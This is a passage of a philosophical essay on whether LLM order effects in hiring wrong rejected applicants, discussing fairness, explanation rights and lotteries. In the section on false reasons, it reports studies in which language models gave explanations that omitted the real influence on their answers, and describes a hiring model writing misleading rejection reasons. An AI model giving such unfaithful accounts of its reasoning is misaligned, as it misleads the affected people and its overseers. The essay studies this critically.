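Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, trained models to predict students' performance, varying only the random seed, a number that determines the random steps in training. The models mostly agreed until the researchers adjusted each one to reduce differences in error rates between groups. The predictions were then consistent for roughly half the students, but for 20% they varied between models about as much as coin flips. Accuracy had fallen only slightly and group fairness had improved,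 so anyone checking only those two measures would have missed the change.

One measure of multiplicity is ambiguity, the share of people about whom at least two models disagree. Long and colleagues prove that it can be very high even among accurate models. If ten models are each wrong about a different 10% of people, every person gets one wrong prediction and nine right ones, so ambiguity is 100% although each model is 90% accurate.

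Real models tend to share many of their mistakes. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examined a system that has helped to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending for over 15 years, and found that similarly accurate models agreed far more than the theoretical worst case would suggest. The researchers handled the remaining disagreement by giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models assigned. A firm with one vacancy can't do the same, because if it gave A and B the best result that each could get from any slot, it would have to select both.

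Disagreement between models may also disappear before it affects anyone if a human makes the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, notes that research on multiplicity has largely lacked evidence on whether this happens. The experiments on slot preference in hiring have the same limitation.

Multiplicity resembles tie-breaking by slot. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) points out that choosing among good models usually favors some people over similar others, and argues that existing studies underestimate the cost to those individuals. But a firm that picks one of several equally accurate models hasn't necessarily served its aims badly, because none of the others would have done better, so its choice needn't be arbitrary by Creel and Hellman's standard.

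Slot preference is harder to excuse in this way, because the firm can often get a better answer from the model it already has by asking in more than one order. The firm also can't attribute B's result to a reasonable disagreement between two good models, since a single model gave both answers. But multiplicity is worse for the individual in one respect. Once a firm has chosen a model that undervalues someone's file, scoring the file again won't help her, whereas B may get a better slot next time.

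How the arbitrariness got into the system may also matter. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, distinguishes choices that developers make deliberately, knowing their effects, from choices they make out of habit or convenience and from arbitrary ones such as a random seed. A developer who shuffles the files to protect applicants has made a deliberate choice, while one who leaves them newest first because the database supplied them that way has followed a convention.

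That difference affects a defence that Creel and Hellman offer for lotteries. They say that an employer who chooses by lottery may have a reason, which is that it thinks a lottery is the fairest method. A firm that shuffles the files on purpose could give that reason for its tie-breaks, but a firm that has never noticed its model's slot preference couldn't, even if the slots happened to be assigned at random.

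### What opponents have to deny

Several published responses do not refute the argument about isolated decisions. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object to the worry about many employers using one algorithm, and someone could accept their objections along with all three premises. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), a work on discrimination law, agrees with Creel and Hellman that people have no general right to decisions based on merit or rational criteria.

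*Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) seems harder to reconcile with Creel and Hellman's view. It argues that when software removes someone's post arbitrarily, the harm to that person is no less severe because the same prediction corrected an error elsewhere. B could likewise say that A's good fortune doesn't make her own harm less severe. But the paper treats an arbitrary removal as a misapplication of rules on freedom of expression, so the person's claim comes from those rules. Creel and Hellman excluded fields with prescribed criteria from the start, and they could accept that B was harmed while denying that the firm wronged her.

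*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan in a book on fairness and machine learning, poses a more direct challenge. It distinguishes inconsistent decisions from those that consistently follow a pointless rule, as when a coach chooses a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. Slot preference can be arbitrary in both ways, since the same two applicants can get different results when their order changes, and the order usually gives the firm no reason to prefer either.

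They accept that private companies are often legally free to make arbitrary decisions. But they think a decider is morally required to justify its method when the stakes are high enough, out of respect for the people affected. They also think people are entitled to similar decisions unless there is a reason to treat them differently. This entitlement conflicts with the second premise, because it makes arbitrariness more than inefficient. The duty to justify a method conflicts with the third premise, at least if a justification has to show that the method serves the firm's aims.

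The two sides also picture employers differently. Creel and Hellman imagine a manager who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reply, in effect, that organisations rarely leave hiring to one person's whims. They argue that organisations use formal procedures partly to prevent arbitrary choices, and that software replacing those procedures should meet the same expectations.

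Their strongest argument doesn't require the firm to have a duty to B to be efficient, the odd duty that Creel and Hellman reject. The firm may instead owe her a justification for setting back an important interest of hers, and efficiency would provide one, such as "this method helps us find better engineers."

Creel and Hellman's view is close to this one. They hold that excluding someone from many opportunities requires justification, and that a non-arbitrary method has at least a weak one. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a single rejection is also serious enough to need justification. Creel and Hellman regard exclusion as less severe when only one or two employers use a tool, while Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think the chance to apply elsewhere may do little to change what people can expect.

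The chapter's evidence for such a duty is fairly weak: people wouldn't tolerate an employer who chose by coin flip or sneaker colour. They might object for other reasons, such as suspecting that a strange criterion conceals prejudice, which Creel and Hellman accept as a possible reason to prohibit irrational decisions. A coin toss between two equally good finalists also seems much less objectionable than a coin toss for every applicant.

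If firms do owe rejected applicants a justification, that won't help B much in a genuine tie. The firm has no reason to prefer either applicant, so it can't owe her one, and it can only justify how it broke the tie. When the slot overturns a preference, the firm did have a reason to choose B. If it also knew about the effect and could have corrected it by running a few more prompts, it could say very little to justify rejecting her.

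## Whether applicants are owed a judgment on their merits

B may have a better complaint than that the firm chose badly by its own standards. She could say that nobody properly considered her application, that the firm broke its word, or that it gave her a false reason for rejecting her. She could also say that she had a claim to the job because she was the best engineer. None of these complaints depends on the firm having a duty to be efficient.

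We can compare the complaints by imagining four employers, each with one vacancy for an engineer. All four reject B, though she might have been hired with better luck.

- The early stopper reads applications in the order they arrived and hires the first person who is good enough. B's file is further down and nobody opens it.
- The coin tosser reads everything, finds A and B equally good and better than the rest, and tosses a coin.
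- The silent firm uses a model that favours the first slot, without knowing it. B is second and gets a rejection with no reasons.
- The explaining firm uses the same model and sends B the reason the model wrote, which is that she lacked experience.

### A duty to consider each applicant

*What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that people who make important decisions about others owe them duties of consideration. The paper describes these duties as both epistemic and practical. Roughly, the decider has to inform itself about the person and then let what it learned bear on the decision in the right way. The paper uses this idea to explain what can be wrong with relying on opaque software to decide on loans or parole.

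The firm that stops early gives B no consideration. The firm that tosses a coin gives her as much as she could ask for, because it tosses the coin only after finding no reason in the files to prefer either applicant. Whether a coin toss is a fair way to choose is a separate question. The two firms that use software are harder to judge, because the model processes B's whole file but her position in the order still determines the result.

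One way to test whether a decider considered a file is to ask whether a better file would have changed the outcome. In the earlier worked example, A was worth 5, B was worth 5.1 and the first slot added 0.2. From the second slot, B needed more than 5.2 to win. She lost with 5.1 but would have won with 5.3, so the model did take her merits into account. From the first slot, she would have won with anything above 4.8, so coming second raised the standard she had to meet by 0.4.

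With a larger slot bonus, perhaps little she could have written would have helped. When the first of two closely matched résumés always wins, as happened with the best résumés that Yin and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini, the differences between them have no effect. A much stronger résumé might still win from the second slot.

B therefore has a complaint about consideration mainly when the slot overturns a preference for her. In that case, the system had the relevant information about her but gave it too little weight. If the slot only breaks a tie, nothing more in her file could have settled the choice, and she is in nearly the same position as someone who loses the coin toss.

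Many shops hire the first competent person who asks, and few people would say that they wrong everyone who would have asked the next day. This is a problem for the claim that applicants are owed a judgment on their merits. If a firm may leave B's file unread, it is hard to see how reading it and giving it slightly too little weight could be worse.

The best answer seems to depend on how much effort is saved. The employer who stops reading early saves days of work, which is a real reason to stop. The silent firm's software has already processed every file, and a second prompt with the files swapped would show whether the order mattered. If the firm knows its software favors one slot and does nothing, it sets back B's interests to save almost no effort, which shows less regard for her than doing so to save a week's work. On this view, a firm owes each applicant as much consideration as her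 interests justify, given the effort required. The employer who stops early may then do nothing wrong, and the same may be true of a firm that had no reason to suspect its software.

Firms that don't know about their software's order effects have probably never thought to check, though some may be avoiding finding out. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to act as lenders using an AI's predictions of who would default. When their bonuses depended on repayment, participants sought the predictions but avoided explanations, which could reveal that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers. The avoidance faded when Chan hid the borrowers' demographics, so participants may have been avoiding evidence of discrimination in particular. An employer has less reason to feel guilty about the order in which applicants are presented.

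It is also unclear why anyone would owe a job applicant consideration. Buijsman, in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, draws on Meyerson and Mackenzie, who hold that a just procedure lets people be heard even when this isn't needed to reach the right result. If that applies to hiring, B has a claim that doesn't depend on how well the firm serves its own aims, so Creel and Hellman's argument doesn't rebut it. But Meyerson and Mackenzie were writing about defendants, who can't take their case elsewhere. Buijsman extends the idea to high-stakes decisions made with AI, and people can reasonably disagree about whether one vacancy at one firm counts as high-stakes.

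A recruiter who makes the final decision may not supply the consideration that the software didn't, though the firm might reply that she can. Buijsman describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse overall than those whose system was 75% accurate, and they spent less time and made fewer clicks. More accurate software may therefore lead recruiters to check less. And if the software passes on only the winner's file, even a careful recruiter can't consider B.

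### What the advertisement promised

Suppose the advertisement asks for experience with databases, and B takes a course because of it. Creel and Hellman allow that an applicant who puts time and energy into an application because of announced criteria might gain a claim that the employer will use those criteria. They are unsure whether such reliance is usually enough to stop an employer from changing its focus. If it is, they would treat B's case like the broken promises they exempt from their argument.

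Slot preference can make B's effort worthless. Suppose A and B are both worth 5, and the course raises B to 5.1. Without a slot bonus, the course would turn a tie into a certain win. With a bonus of 0.2 for the first slot, at temperature 0, the effort the firm invited changes nothing in either order. If B comes first, she would have won without the course, by 5.2 to 5. If she comes second, she loses even with it, by 5.1 to 5.2.

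B would have won the job from either slot if she had taken a longer course that raised her above 5.2. The advertisement was therefore accurate about what the firm valued and misled her only about the value of a small improvement, though small improvements may be all that finalists have left to make.

Whether the firm also broke a promise depends on what it wrote. Most advertisements list the qualities an employer wants without promising to use only those. If the firm wrote that it would appoint the strongest candidate on the listed criteria, letting the slot overturn a preference for B probably breaks that promise. Letting the slot break a tie doesn't, because the two candidates tied as strongest and the firm appointed one of them. The coin tosser keeps its word for the same reason. The early stopper breaks its word if it announced a closing date, because applicants will take that to mean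 the firm will look at anything that arrives in time. If it announced that it would hire as soon as it found someone suitable, B can't complain of a broken promise.

An employer could remove this ground of complaint by adding a line to the advertisement saying that software compares the applicants and that the order of the files may affect close results. Nobody could then rely on the order having no effect. But B's position in the contest would be the same, and she would probably still object, so the broken promise can't be her only objection.

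### Rejecting someone with a false reason

The firm that gives explanations told B that she lacked experience. If the files had been in the other order, it would have hired B and sent A a letter about some shortcoming of A's.

Every statement in the letter about B's file may be true. Perhaps she does have a year less experience than A, and she might have won from the second slot if extra experience had raised her total by more than 0.1. But B will conclude from the letter that A was the stronger applicant, when in cases where the slot overturned a preference, the system ranked B higher apart from the slot's effect.

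Researchers have found that language models can give reasons that leave out a real influence on their answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose option A on new questions, including when it was wrong, and their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, put hints about the answer into prompts. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged doing so only about a quarter of the time. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither involved hiring. They show that a model can give a false reason of this sort, but not how many applicants receive one.

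When two candidates are tied, models sometimes give the honest answer and decline to choose. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) asked several models to choose between two candidates described with the same adjectives in a different order. Claude refused every time, explaining that it could not meaningfully distinguish them, and ChatGPT refused in some cases. An employer that requires the model to pick a winner and give a reason rules out that answer, and encourages the model to find a difference that matters less than its reply suggests.

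A decisive choice isn't good evidence of a real difference between candidates. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) used prompts that should have given a particular candidate a probability of 0.5 in the control condition. GPT-4 often gave a probability close to zero or one instead, and reordering the candidates changed it markedly.

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Vredenburgh gives an account of why bad explanations matter. She takes a right to be a limit on what decision-makers may do. The limit must be necessary to protect an important and widely shared interest from a threat, and the burden it imposes must be tolerable. The interest here is what she calls informed self-advocacy, which includes being able to represent your interests to decision-makers, plan how to meet their rules, and hold them to account for mistakes.

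A false reason damages the last two abilities. Vredenburgh notes that false explanations are useless or harmful, because people change their behaviour without getting closer to their goals, or fail to hold the decider to account. Besides losing the job, B might spend six months gaining experience she wouldn't have needed had her file come first. She also won't ask for a second run with the files swapped, because the letter gives her no reason to suspect the order.

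Vredenburgh's argument may not entitle B to an explanation at all. It covers hierarchical institutions that people can't reasonably avoid, and she leaves open how far it extends into the labour market. She also thinks less is at stake in one employer's decision about one application than in a decision about credit. Where the right to an explanation applies, it mostly requires a general description of the rules and the reasons for them. She doesn't think deciders have to reconstruct how each decision came about, since that could be too burdensome.

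A general description might not help B much. The silent firm could truthfully tell her that its software compares applicants against the advertised requirements, and explain why those requirements matter for the job. Vredenburgh accepts that such descriptions may be only approximately true of a complex process. An approximate description is likely to leave out an order effect that matters only in close contests, even though that effect decided B's result.

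She also proposes free experts who could collect many people's cases and look for patterns. Such an expert might discover an order effect, but only if the firm had recorded each applicant's place in the order.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases there is no right to an explanation, because such a right would usually be superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or worse than other ways of securing what people need from it. They accept that occasionally only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider those cases too rare to support a general right.

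Even if applicants aren't owed a judgment on their merits, B still has a complaint against the explaining firm. It may not have owed her a reason, but it shouldn't have given her a false one. Similarly, nobody has to give a stranger directions, but someone who chooses to give them shouldn't make them up.

The firm didn't lie if it believed what the model wrote. But without checking, it told B something that she was likely to act on, when swapping two files would often have exposed the problem. That looks like negligence. If the firm learns about the slot preference and keeps sending the same letters, it is deceiving people. This wrong doesn't depend on whether the slot overturned a preference. In a tie, "you lacked experience" is equally misleading, because A was no better overall.

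The silent firm avoids this complaint by giving no reasons. This is an awkward result because it gives employers a motive to explain less. The firm that tosses a coin can easily explain its decision by telling B that she and another applicant were equally good and that she lost the toss. She would learn that she had no shortcoming to correct and that the same application could well succeed elsewhere.

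### Whether the best engineer has a claim to the job

Philosophers disagree about whether the best-qualified applicant has a claim to the job itself. In *Deserving Jobs* (1992), Miller defends the idea that she deserves it. He starts from the view that people deserve rewards in proportion to what they contribute. Jobs carry rewards, so giving a job to the person who will contribute most makes it more likely that rewards will match contributions. If Miller is right, then when the slot overturns a preference for B, she can object that the firm gave A something she deserved, as well as that it chose inefficiently.

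Segall denies that applicants are owed a judgment on their merits in *Should the Best Qualified Be Appointed?* (2012). He is a luck egalitarian, so he objects to people being worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Being listed second is bad luck of that kind, but having less talent largely is too. A luck egalitarian might dislike how much B lost by being listed second without thinking that she had a stronger claim than A to the post.

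Walzer takes a middle position in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He denies that anyone deserves an office before getting it, but holds that candidates have a right to equal consideration. His view fits B's case better than either extreme because it explains why it matters that she needed an extra 0.4 from the second slot, even if nobody had a prior claim to the job.

Miller's view is also hard to apply here. B has to show that she was the best engineer, and the system's slight preference for her is poor evidence of that. When two applicants are close enough for the slot to matter, nobody can say with much confidence who deserved to win. The best-qualified applicant's claim is strongest when she is well ahead of the others, but then the slot usually makes no difference, except perhaps in long lists.

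The early stopper is again a hard case for this complaint. If the best engineer always had a strong claim to the job, hiring the first suitable person would wrong her whenever her file was further down. Most people don't seem to believe that, so either the claim is weak or the cost of finding her can outweigh it. But a firm that has already ranked B first, and can discover this by running some extra prompts, can't claim that finding the best applicant would have been too expensive.

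### Whether human reviewers do any better

An employer accused of any of this could reply that people are no better, and the evidence supports that to a considerable extent. *Daily Horizons* (Simonsohn and Gino, 2013) examined more than 9,000 interviews with applicants to an MBA programme. Interviewers who had already given high scores to several people that day tended to give the next applicant a lower one. They seemed to expect a normal mix of strong and weak applicants each day, although a day's interviews are too few to guarantee that. An applicant could therefore lose marks because of who happened to be interviewed earlier that day.

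In their book *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) use the word for unwanted variation between judgments that ought to agree. Part of it comes from differences between people, and part from the same person judging differently on different occasions. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters pricing the same case to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. Applied's reviewers, too, gave higher ratings to answers they read first.

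These figures don't show whether order affects people or models more in hiring, because the studies of human reviewers mostly measured shifts in scores, while many of the experiments on models counted wins in comparisons between applicants of similar quality. A small shift in a human reviewer's scores could also decide many such comparisons.

The comparison with a human reader is still relevant to what B can demand. If the alternative was a tired manager, B can't assume that she would have had a fairer reading, and the firm may not have made her worse off by switching to software. This helps to excuse the decision to use a model, but not the decision to leave the slot preference in place. The firm can rerun the model in seconds with the two applicants in the opposite order, which it can't do with an interviewer who remembers them. Since what a firm owes B plausibly depends on how difficult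 it is to provide, the firm may owe her more when it uses software, even if the software is no less consistent than a person.

People also give unreliable accounts of their own reasons. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) discusses an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the picture they had rejected and asked them to justify choosing it. Most didn't notice, and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Some philosophers conclude that human decisions are as opaque as those of AI systems, and that we shouldn't demand more accurate explanations from them than we accept from people.

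Peters replies that giving a reason often changes what a person does next. A recruiter who tells B that she lacked database experience commits herself to that criterion and will feel some pressure to apply it to the next applicant. Her explanation may have been a poor account of why she rejected B, but it becomes a better guide to her later decisions. The AI explanation systems that Peters discusses don't regulate later decisions in this way.

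He claims only that this sometimes makes human decisions more transparent and trustworthy, and a recruiter can give a reason and then ignore it. Language models differ somewhat from the systems he had in mind, because reasons that a model writes before its verdict can influence the verdict. But nothing carries over to a fresh prompt, so the reason that the explaining firm gave B doesn't constrain how its software treats the next applicant. The firm could make the software more consistent by adding that reason to the instructions for later comparisons, but it would then be judging later applicants by a standard it adopted only because B's file came second.

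## Whether a random slot is a fair lottery

If the firm shuffled the files, it can tell B that she had the same chance of the favoured slot as A. When people can't divide something, they often give everyone an equal chance of getting it, and most people think that is fair. *On Fair Lotteries* (Stone, 2008) describes how James Watson and Francis Crick tossed a coin to decide whose name would come first on their famous DNA paper. Jølstad (2023) discusses using lotteries to stay impartial when the criteria for setting health care priorities produce a tie. If those draws are fair, a draw for slots might be fair too.

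The mathematics supports the firm, at least for applicants whom the system would otherwise rank equal. Suppose there are n of them, and whoever is in slot 1 wins with probability p₁, whoever is in slot 2 with probability p₂, and so on. Someone has to win, so these probabilities add up to 1. If every applicant is equally likely to land in every slot, A's chance of winning is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n = 1/n

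If a model choosing among three résumés strongly favours the middle slot, the chances of selection from each slot might be 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Each applicant's overall chance is still 1/3 if the firm assigns the slots at random, even if it doesn't know that its model favours a slot.

### Before the draw and after it

In a 1967 comment on John Harsanyi's defence of utilitarianism, the economist Peter Diamond gave the standard example of why such chances might matter. In his example, a government must choose between two policies without knowing which of two equally likely situations will arise. Each number measures how well off a person ends up.

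| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First policy | A gets 1, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 0 |
| Second policy | A gets 1, B gets 0 | A gets 0, B gets 1 |

Total welfare is 1 under both policies, so someone who cares only about the total has no reason to prefer either. Diamond preferred the second because it gives B "a fair shake". If the favoured slot always wins, a firm that always lists A first follows the first policy, and a firm that assigns the slots by coin toss follows the second.

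Any method of filling one vacancy leaves one of two applicants without the job. In situation 1 that applicant is B, who ends up with nothing under either policy. One can object that the second policy therefore makes her no better off in that situation, but if ending up with nothing were enough for a complaint, she could complain about any method.

Each person's chance matters more when the applicants aren't equal. In the earlier example, where B was better by 0.1 and the first slot added 0.2, shuffling gave each of them a 50% chance at temperature 0. B may object to having an equal chance, since the system's own ranking put her ahead.

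If A and B were tied and the draw was fair, losing doesn't entitle B to another draw, because A could then demand a third on the same grounds if she lost the second. So where the lottery defence works, it also explains why B has no right of appeal.

### Chances as a substitute for the job

In *Fairness* (1990), the philosopher John Broome offers an explanation of why lotteries are fair. He separates claims from other reasons for giving someone a good. A person has a claim to something if others owe it to her, not merely if it would be useful for her to have it. Broome holds that fairness requires people to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. If two people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, an equal chance of getting it is a partial substitute for an equal share.

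The requirement is about how people fare relative to each other. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome as accepting that fairness is perfectly achieved if all the candidates get the same amount, even if each gets nothing. Rejecting both A and B would therefore be perfectly fair. The firm has other reasons to fill the post, and the lottery lets it do so with less unfairness than simply picking A.

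On Broome's account, a lottery is fair only if the applicants have equal claims and equal chances. Shuffling the files gives tied applicants equal chances. It is harder to show that their claims are equal, because A and B may have no claim to the job at all. Miller thinks the best-qualified applicant deserves it, but many people would say that the firm owes the job to nobody. If so, there are no claims to satisfy, and Broome's theory doesn't imply that the draw is fair or unfair. A firm that denies applicants have any claim to the job can't consistently say that the draw satisfied their claims equally.

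Suppose applicants do have claims, and that better applicants have stronger ones. Broome's theory then gives a surprising answer when B is slightly better. If A's claim has strength 5 and B's has strength 5.1, proportionate chances would be

A: 5 / 10.1 = 49.5%

B: 5.1 / 10.1 = 50.5%

The shuffled slots give each of them 50%, which is very close. Always choosing B, as the system would without the slot bonus, gives A no chance and ignores her claim. On this calculation, the slot preference made the decision fairer to both.

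But the calculation depends heavily on where the scale starts. If only ability above some minimum gives an applicant a claim, and the minimum is 4.9, A's claim has strength 0.1 and B's has strength 0.2. B should then have a two-thirds chance, so 50% is too low. The firm can't determine from the model's output which scale is right. Broome also thinks other considerations can outweigh fairness, so the value of hiring the better engineer might justify choosing B outright.

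Slot preference also doesn't assign chances as a proportional lottery would. An applicant behind by 0.19 has the same chance as her rival, while one behind by 0.21 has none. That cutoff comes from the size of the slot bonus, which nobody chose. An employer might reasonably treat small differences as ties because its scores are imprecise, but it would need to decide how small a difference counts as a tie.

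### Keeping bad reasons out

Stone's *Why Lotteries Are Just* (2007) attributes the fairness of lotteries to the reasons they exclude. If A and B have equally strong claims, any reason for choosing A over B, such as friendship or prejudice, shouldn't count. A lottery prevents the decider from acting on such reasons. In *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, Stone calls this a sanitizing effect, in which the decision uses no reasons, good or bad.

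A lottery suits a tie, because no good reason remains for choosing one candidate over the other. It is less suitable when B is the better engineer, because it then excludes a good reason for choosing her along with the bad ones. According to a review of Stone's book *The Luck of the Draw*, his rule for such cases is that a lottery is appropriate when the bad reasons it excludes outweigh the good ones.

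Language models sometimes score people for bad reasons, so the firm might use this rule in its defence. Suppose A and B both deserve a score of 5, but the model adds 0.1 to B's score because of her name. Without a slot effect, B always wins. If the files are shuffled and whoever lands in the favoured slot gets a bonus of 0.2, each of them wins half the time, and the name makes no difference to the result.

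But the slot bonus blocks bad reasons only when they are too weak to overcome it. If B is really worth 5.15, on merit alone she would win only from the first slot. The extra 0.1 for her name puts her 0.25 ahead, so she wins from both. A firm worried about names would do better to remove them than to hope that file order cancels their influence.

Stone (2009), in *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, also considers why the decider uses a lottery. The paper sets out three conditions for justice when several people have equally strong claims to a scarce good: efficient outcomes, fair outcomes and fair treatment. Fair treatment can be seen only in the intentions of whoever allocates the good, so nobody can check it by looking at who got what. Two firms could produce the same list of winners, one because it shuffled the files to avoid favouring anyone and the other because its database happened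 to return them in no particular order. Only the first firm has clearly treated A and B fairly in this sense.

Good intentions don't guarantee equal chances. A firm could want to be impartial but use a faulty shuffling program that usually puts late applications at the end.

### A draw with poor mixing

*Let them Eat Chances* (Wasserman, 1996) begins with the political theorist Jon Elster's report that people challenged the US draft lotteries of 1940 and 1970 because the selection wasn't properly random. The birth dates came out in clusters that would have been extremely unlikely if the organisers had mixed the lots thoroughly. Nobody seems to have suspected the organisers of intentionally or knowingly favouring any group. Elster asked whether the imperfect randomness made the draft unfair.

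If fairness requires equal physical chances, the draft lottery was unfair, because poor mixing favoured some dates. But that standard is hard to apply even to a coin toss, since the way the coin leaves the thumb may already determine how it lands. If fairness requires only that nobody had more reason to expect one result than another, the lottery may have been fair, because nobody knew which dates the mixing favoured.

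George Sher's *What Makes a Lottery Fair?* (1980) puts more emphasis on control. Roughly, a draw between people with equal claims is fair if nobody's preference about who should win determines the result. The draft would pass this test, and so would a faulty shuffling program if nobody knew about the fault. A model's bias toward the first slot would also pass, because it isn't a bias toward A or B.

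The draw fails once someone who cares about the result can influence it. A recruiter who knows that the first slot helps could put a friend's file there. Even with honest shuffling, she could keep running the comparison until her friend won. If each run gives him a 50% chance, three attempts give him

1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

or 87.5%. Applicants may have some control too. If an employer's software passed files to a model in Tribepad's default order, most recently updated first, an applicant who knew about it could make a trivial change to her application every morning. A draw that was fair while nobody understood it would become a contest in understanding it.

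Wasserman's title expresses a different doubt, about whether chances are goods that justice requires anyone to distribute. A hungry person who had a 50% chance of a meal and lost is still hungry. If a chance is worth nothing to someone who loses, it is a poor substitute for a share. The lottery may still be fair because it is impartial, but in that case the firm shouldn't tell B that her chance was a half share.

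This doubt also makes it hard for B to argue that the second slot deprived her of 80 percentage points' worth of some good. She has to argue instead that the firm showed partiality in choosing, or that it ignored a good reason to choose her.

### Whether ignorance is enough

Many firms may not shuffle applications. If the list puts the newest application first, B can be very likely to lose just because she applied a day before A. But if nobody knows which slot the model favours, someone who knew only that A and B were equally good would still put B's chance at 50%.

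People accept something similar with coins. If a referee tosses a coin, covers it and then asks a captain to call, the captain has no complaint that the coin has already landed, because nobody who could use the result knows it. Their ignorance seems to be enough to make the toss fair, since it prevents favouritism just as well as tossing after the call would.

A fixed order differs from the covered coin when there is more than one vacancy. If applicants are sorted by date, someone who came second may come first next time. But SAP's documentation describes sorting candidates by first name, which would put an applicant called Zoe last in almost every list. She could keep losing even if no employer knew of the effect and each decision looked like a fair draw to everyone involved.

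Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, suggests that a lottery can give losers a reason to accept losing, because they lost through a non-arbitrary procedure that they could easily have won. B could easily have won if the firm had shuffled the files. Perhaps she could also have won by applying a day later. That reason is much harder to give Zoe, who would have needed a different name to win.

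Ignorance can therefore clear a firm of favouritism, but it doesn't give every loser a reason to accept the result. A single test can also end that ignorance. Once the firm knows that its model favours the top of the list, it is choosing to let the date affect the result if it leaves the files in date order.

### How people react to coin tosses

Even if a random slot is fair in theory, applicants might not accept it. Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, ran ten experiments with Dutch students to find out when people accept decisions made by chance. In the main story, a 69-year-old woman and a 32-year-old man arrive after a car crash at a hospital with one intensive care unit. The man caused the crash but has longer to live. One group judged whether the arguments for saving one patient were stronger or the two sides were equal. Another group could choose whom to save or toss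 a coin.

Keren and Teigen found a large gap between the two groups' figures when the stakes were high. The figures should be similar if people who see no difference are happy to leave the choice to chance. In the version below, they asked which arguments or decisions were fairest.

| Decision | Judged the arguments equal | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 59% | 17% |
| Intensive care, asked about fairness | 76% | 36% |
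| Kidney transplant | 53% | 26% |
| First author of an article | 42% | 30% |
| Play or concert | 42% | 52% |

In the last two cases the difference wasn't statistically significant. A job matters more than an evening out and less than a life, so these results don't show exactly how people would react to a coin toss for a vacancy. The closest case is probably authorship, where Watson and Crick would have been in the minority, though not a tiny one.

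One variation closely resembles an order effect. Keren and Teigen told some participants that the hospital had two units, one offering an 80% chance of survival and the other 40%, so the coin decided only who got the better chance, as a shuffle decides who gets the better slot. About 29% chose the coin, nearly the same as the 31% who chose it when it decided who would live. So a firm probably won't satisfy B by pointing out that the second slot still left her with some chance.

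The wording mattered much more. The third option was chosen by 30% of people when it was to toss a coin, 67% when it was to "use a random device", and 78% when it was to give both patients an equal chance. All three wordings can describe the same act. People seem to approve of equal chances in the abstract but dislike the methods that provide them. "We randomise presentation order to ensure equal treatment" would probably upset fewer applicants than "we tossed a coin and you lost", even if the second described the effect more honestly.

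Keren and Teigen explain the conflict by distinguishing two kinds of fairness. A coin satisfies distributional fairness because it gives everyone the same chance, and participants who ranked several random methods named the coin the fairest more often than any other. But people also expect that in a fair procedure someone will weigh the reasons and take responsibility for the choice, which doesn't happen with a coin toss. The experiments don't prove that this expectation is justified, and Keren and Teigen think a coin was the most sensible choice in their two main stories.

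Participants were more tolerant of a coin toss when the alternative was worse. In one experiment, they gave tossing a coin for a kidney an average rating of 3.73 on a scale from 0 to 10. The average rose to 5.53 when the doctor was distantly related to one of the patients. This fits Stone's view that lotteries are useful for keeping bad reasons out of decisions. It also suggests that an employer would have a better case for a draw if it could name the bias the draw prevented.

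### A lottery nobody announced

Chance may be easier to accept when people can't see it. Keren and Teigen describe the semi-final of the 1968 European football championship, which Italy won against the Soviet Union on a coin toss after extra time. The result was so unpopular that penalty kicks replaced the toss. They suggest that penalties also leave the result partly to chance, but look like a test of skill. They quote Elster's remark that "rather than accept the limits of reason, we prefer the rituals of reason".

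Suppose two equally good résumés are shuffled, and a language model always picks the first and then writes a paragraph about the winner's experience. The shuffle determines the outcome, but the recruiter sees what looks like a reasoned decision. Neither the recruiter nor the rejected candidate would call it a lottery.

Whether this is still a lottery depends on what lotteries are supposed to do. If they only have to provide equal chances, secrecy makes no difference, since B's chance was 50% whether or not anyone told her. Secrecy also makes no difference if they only have to keep bad reasons out of the decision, since an honest firm can do that by shuffling the files without telling anyone.

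Someone who holds a lottery decides to let chance choose. A firm making that decision can ask whether the applicants are really tied, how large a difference between them it is willing to ignore, and whether it should award the job by chance. A firm that doesn't know an applicant's slot affects the result has asked none of these questions, so it can't offer the usual defence that it considered the reasons and found them equal.

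A firm therefore seems able to justify its decision to B by citing the lottery only if it adopted the lottery deliberately. Otherwise, it is just describing how the decision happened. A firm that shuffled the files because a careful engineer thought it good practice is an intermediate case, since it chose to randomise the order but perhaps did not realise that the order would pick the winner.

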